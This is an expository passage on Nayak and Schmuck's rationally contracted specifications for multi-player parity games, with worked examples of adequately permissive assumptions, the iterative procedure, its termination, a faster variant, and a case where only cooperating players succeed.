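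As long as neither player moves to v4, Player 0 can visit t0 whenever the token is at s, and Player 1 can visit t1 whenever it is at v3, so they do not need to agree on a route. It is enough to require that Player 0 never takes the edge from t0 to v4 and Player 1 never takes the edge from v3 to v4.

### Assumptions that players compute about themselves

Nayak and Schmuck turn these requirements into contracted specifications of the same form as in the cooperative contracts, Ψ_p ∧ (Ψ_¬p ⇒ Φ_p). In a cooperative contract, each player computes the assumptions it needs the others to satisfy, whereas here Player p computes an adequately permissive assumption (APA) on *itself* for its own goal.

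An assumption about a Player p who pursues its own goal Φ_p describes how Player p has to behave so that the other players could still help it reach Φ_p. The others can rely on this behavior because it serves Player p's own goal, and it may happen to help them too.

Nayak and Schmuck call the contracted specifications *rationally contracted* if each player can win its own specification alone from the starting vertex and every combination of such winning strategies is a winning secure equilibrium. As with the cooperative contracts, they also require that no joint solution is lost.

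The players can find suitable assumptions by repeating three steps:

1. Form the contracted specifications, using "true" for every Ψ_p in the first round.
2. Check whether each player can win its own specification alone from the starting vertex. If so, return the specifications.
3. Otherwise, let each Player p compute an APA on itself for the goal Ψ_¬p ∧ Φ_p, and add it to Ψ_p.

Every resulting combination of strategies is secure because no player can change its strategy alone and reach its own goal while making another player fail. Suppose Player p changes its strategy while all the others keep theirs. The others still do their duties, so the play satisfies Ψ_¬p. If Player p also reaches Φ_p, the play satisfies Ψ_p, because permissiveness ensures that Ψ_p never excludes a play that satisfies both Ψ_¬p and Φ_p. All the duties then hold, so all the other players reach their goals too.

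This protects the others from a selfish player, but not from one that is faulty or willing to lose. Nayak and Schmuck use rationality only to derive the specifications. Designers then build components that satisfy them, so the components do not need to reason about their own interests or be able to punish one another.

### A game that takes three rounds

Nayak and Schmuck demonstrate the procedure on a game with six vertices, which we call w0 to w5. The token starts at w0. Player 0 owns w0 and can keep the token there or move it to w1 or w3. Player 1 owns w1 and w3, and can move the token from w1 to w0, w2 or w5, and from w3 to w0 or w4. The token can never leave w2, w4 or w5. Player 0 wants the token to end up at w4 or w5, and Player 1 wants it to end up at w5.

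In the table, to "limit" an edge again means to take it only finitely often.

| Round | Player 0's duty | Player 1's duty | Who can win alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | neither player |
| 2 | limit (w0, w0) | never take (w1, w2) or (w3, w4), limit (w1, w0) | only Player 0 |
| 3 | limit (w0, w0) and (w0, w3) | as in round 2 | both players |

In the second round, Player 0 can still keep moving the token to w3. Player 1 will not move the token to w4, so Player 1 has to send it back to w0, and neither player ever reaches its goal. In the third round, Player 0 takes into account that Player 1 will never move to w4. Going to w3 is then useless to Player 0, so it has its own reason to stop going there.

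The assume-admissible rule finds no solution here. Always moving to w3 is an admissible strategy for Player 0, because Player 1 might then move the token to w4. No strategy of Player 1 that avoids w4 can reach w5 against this Player 0 strategy. A second round of eliminating dominated strategies would remove it, but the rule uses only one round. Nayak says there are also games in which only the assume-admissible rule succeeds, though this example does not show that.

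### Why the procedure may not end

Each round can only make the assumptions stricter, but there are infinitely many plays to exclude, so the procedure may keep excluding plays forever. The cooperative procedure avoids this because its new goals are always parity goals on the same graph. Here, the combined goal Ψ_¬p ∧ Φ_p usually cannot be expressed as a parity condition on the current graph, so the players have to build a larger graph. The graph may grow in every round, and each new game may be harder to solve.

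The variant mentioned earlier, which drops the live groups from each APA, is faster. Solving a parity game under the remaining conditions requires only small changes to the original graph, such as splitting each co-live edge with a new vertex of suitable priority. The graph no longer grows from round to round. The variant eventually stops because the graph has finitely many edges and every round must add a condition to at least one of them.

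Nayak's bound on the variant's running time is exponential in the number of priorities because the bound is based on an older parity game solver. With the polynomial-time solver reported in 2026, the whole variant would take polynomial time.

If the variant returns specifications, they are rationally contracted and lose no joint solution. But it may fail where the full procedure succeeds. Suppose that in the three-vertex game Player 0 wants the token to visit v2 infinitely often and Player 1 wants it to visit v1 infinitely often. In the full procedure, Player 1's goal gives it the duty to keep moving the token from v0 to v1, which is what Player 0 needs. The variant drops this duty, so Player 0 cannot win alone and the variant returns no specifications.

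The variant loses nothing for co-Büchi goals, because their assumptions contain no live groups. It also solves the game with t0 and t1, where the unsafe edges to v4 are enough.

We can include the outside world by adding a player whose goal is "true". If the designers assume that the world satisfies a formula Φ_env, they can make Φ_env that player's goal instead. The controllers must then leave the world able to satisfy Φ_env, so they cannot win by forcing the world to violate it.

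### When only cooperating players succeed

Nayak gives an example with five vertices, a to e, in which cooperating players have a solution but selfish ones do not. The token starts at a, which belongs to Player 0. Player 0 can wait there or move the token to b or c. Player 1 makes all the other choices:

- From b, it can return the token to a or move it to d, where the token stays forever.
- From c, it can move the token to a or e.
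- From e, it can move the token back to c or wait.

Player 0 wants the token to visit c infinitely often. Player 1 wants it to eventually stay in {c, e}. Both succeed if Player 0 moves the token to c and Player 1 then moves it back and forth between c and e. The two kinds of contract impose different duties:

| | Cooperating players | Selfish players |
|---|---|---|
| Player 0's duty | limit (a, a) and (a, b) | if a recurs, keep taking (a, c) |
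| Player 1's duty | never take (b, d) and, if e recurs, keep taking (e, c) | never take (b, d), limit (c, a) |
| Can both win alone? | yes | no, only Player 1 |

A selfish Player 1 has no reason to return the token from e to c, so its duty does not include that edge. Player 1 can do its duty and reach its goal by waiting at e forever, and Player 0 then fails. Nayak reports that further rounds produce the same assumptions. The procedure in the 2024 paper checks for this repetition, stops and reports failure. The main version in the thesis leaves out the check and would repeat the same round forever.

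The game has no winning secure equilibrium, so a better procedure would not help. If Player 0 ever moves the token to c, Player 1 can take it to e and stay there, which achieves Player 1's goal and makes Player 0 fail. If Player 0 never moves the token to c, neither player reaches its goal.

However, waiting at e does not help Player 1 achieve its own goal, since Player 1 also succeeds by going back and forth. The cooperative solution is therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium. It fails to be a secure equilibrium only because a secure equilibrium must also hold against players who would harm others whenever doing so does not hurt their own goals.
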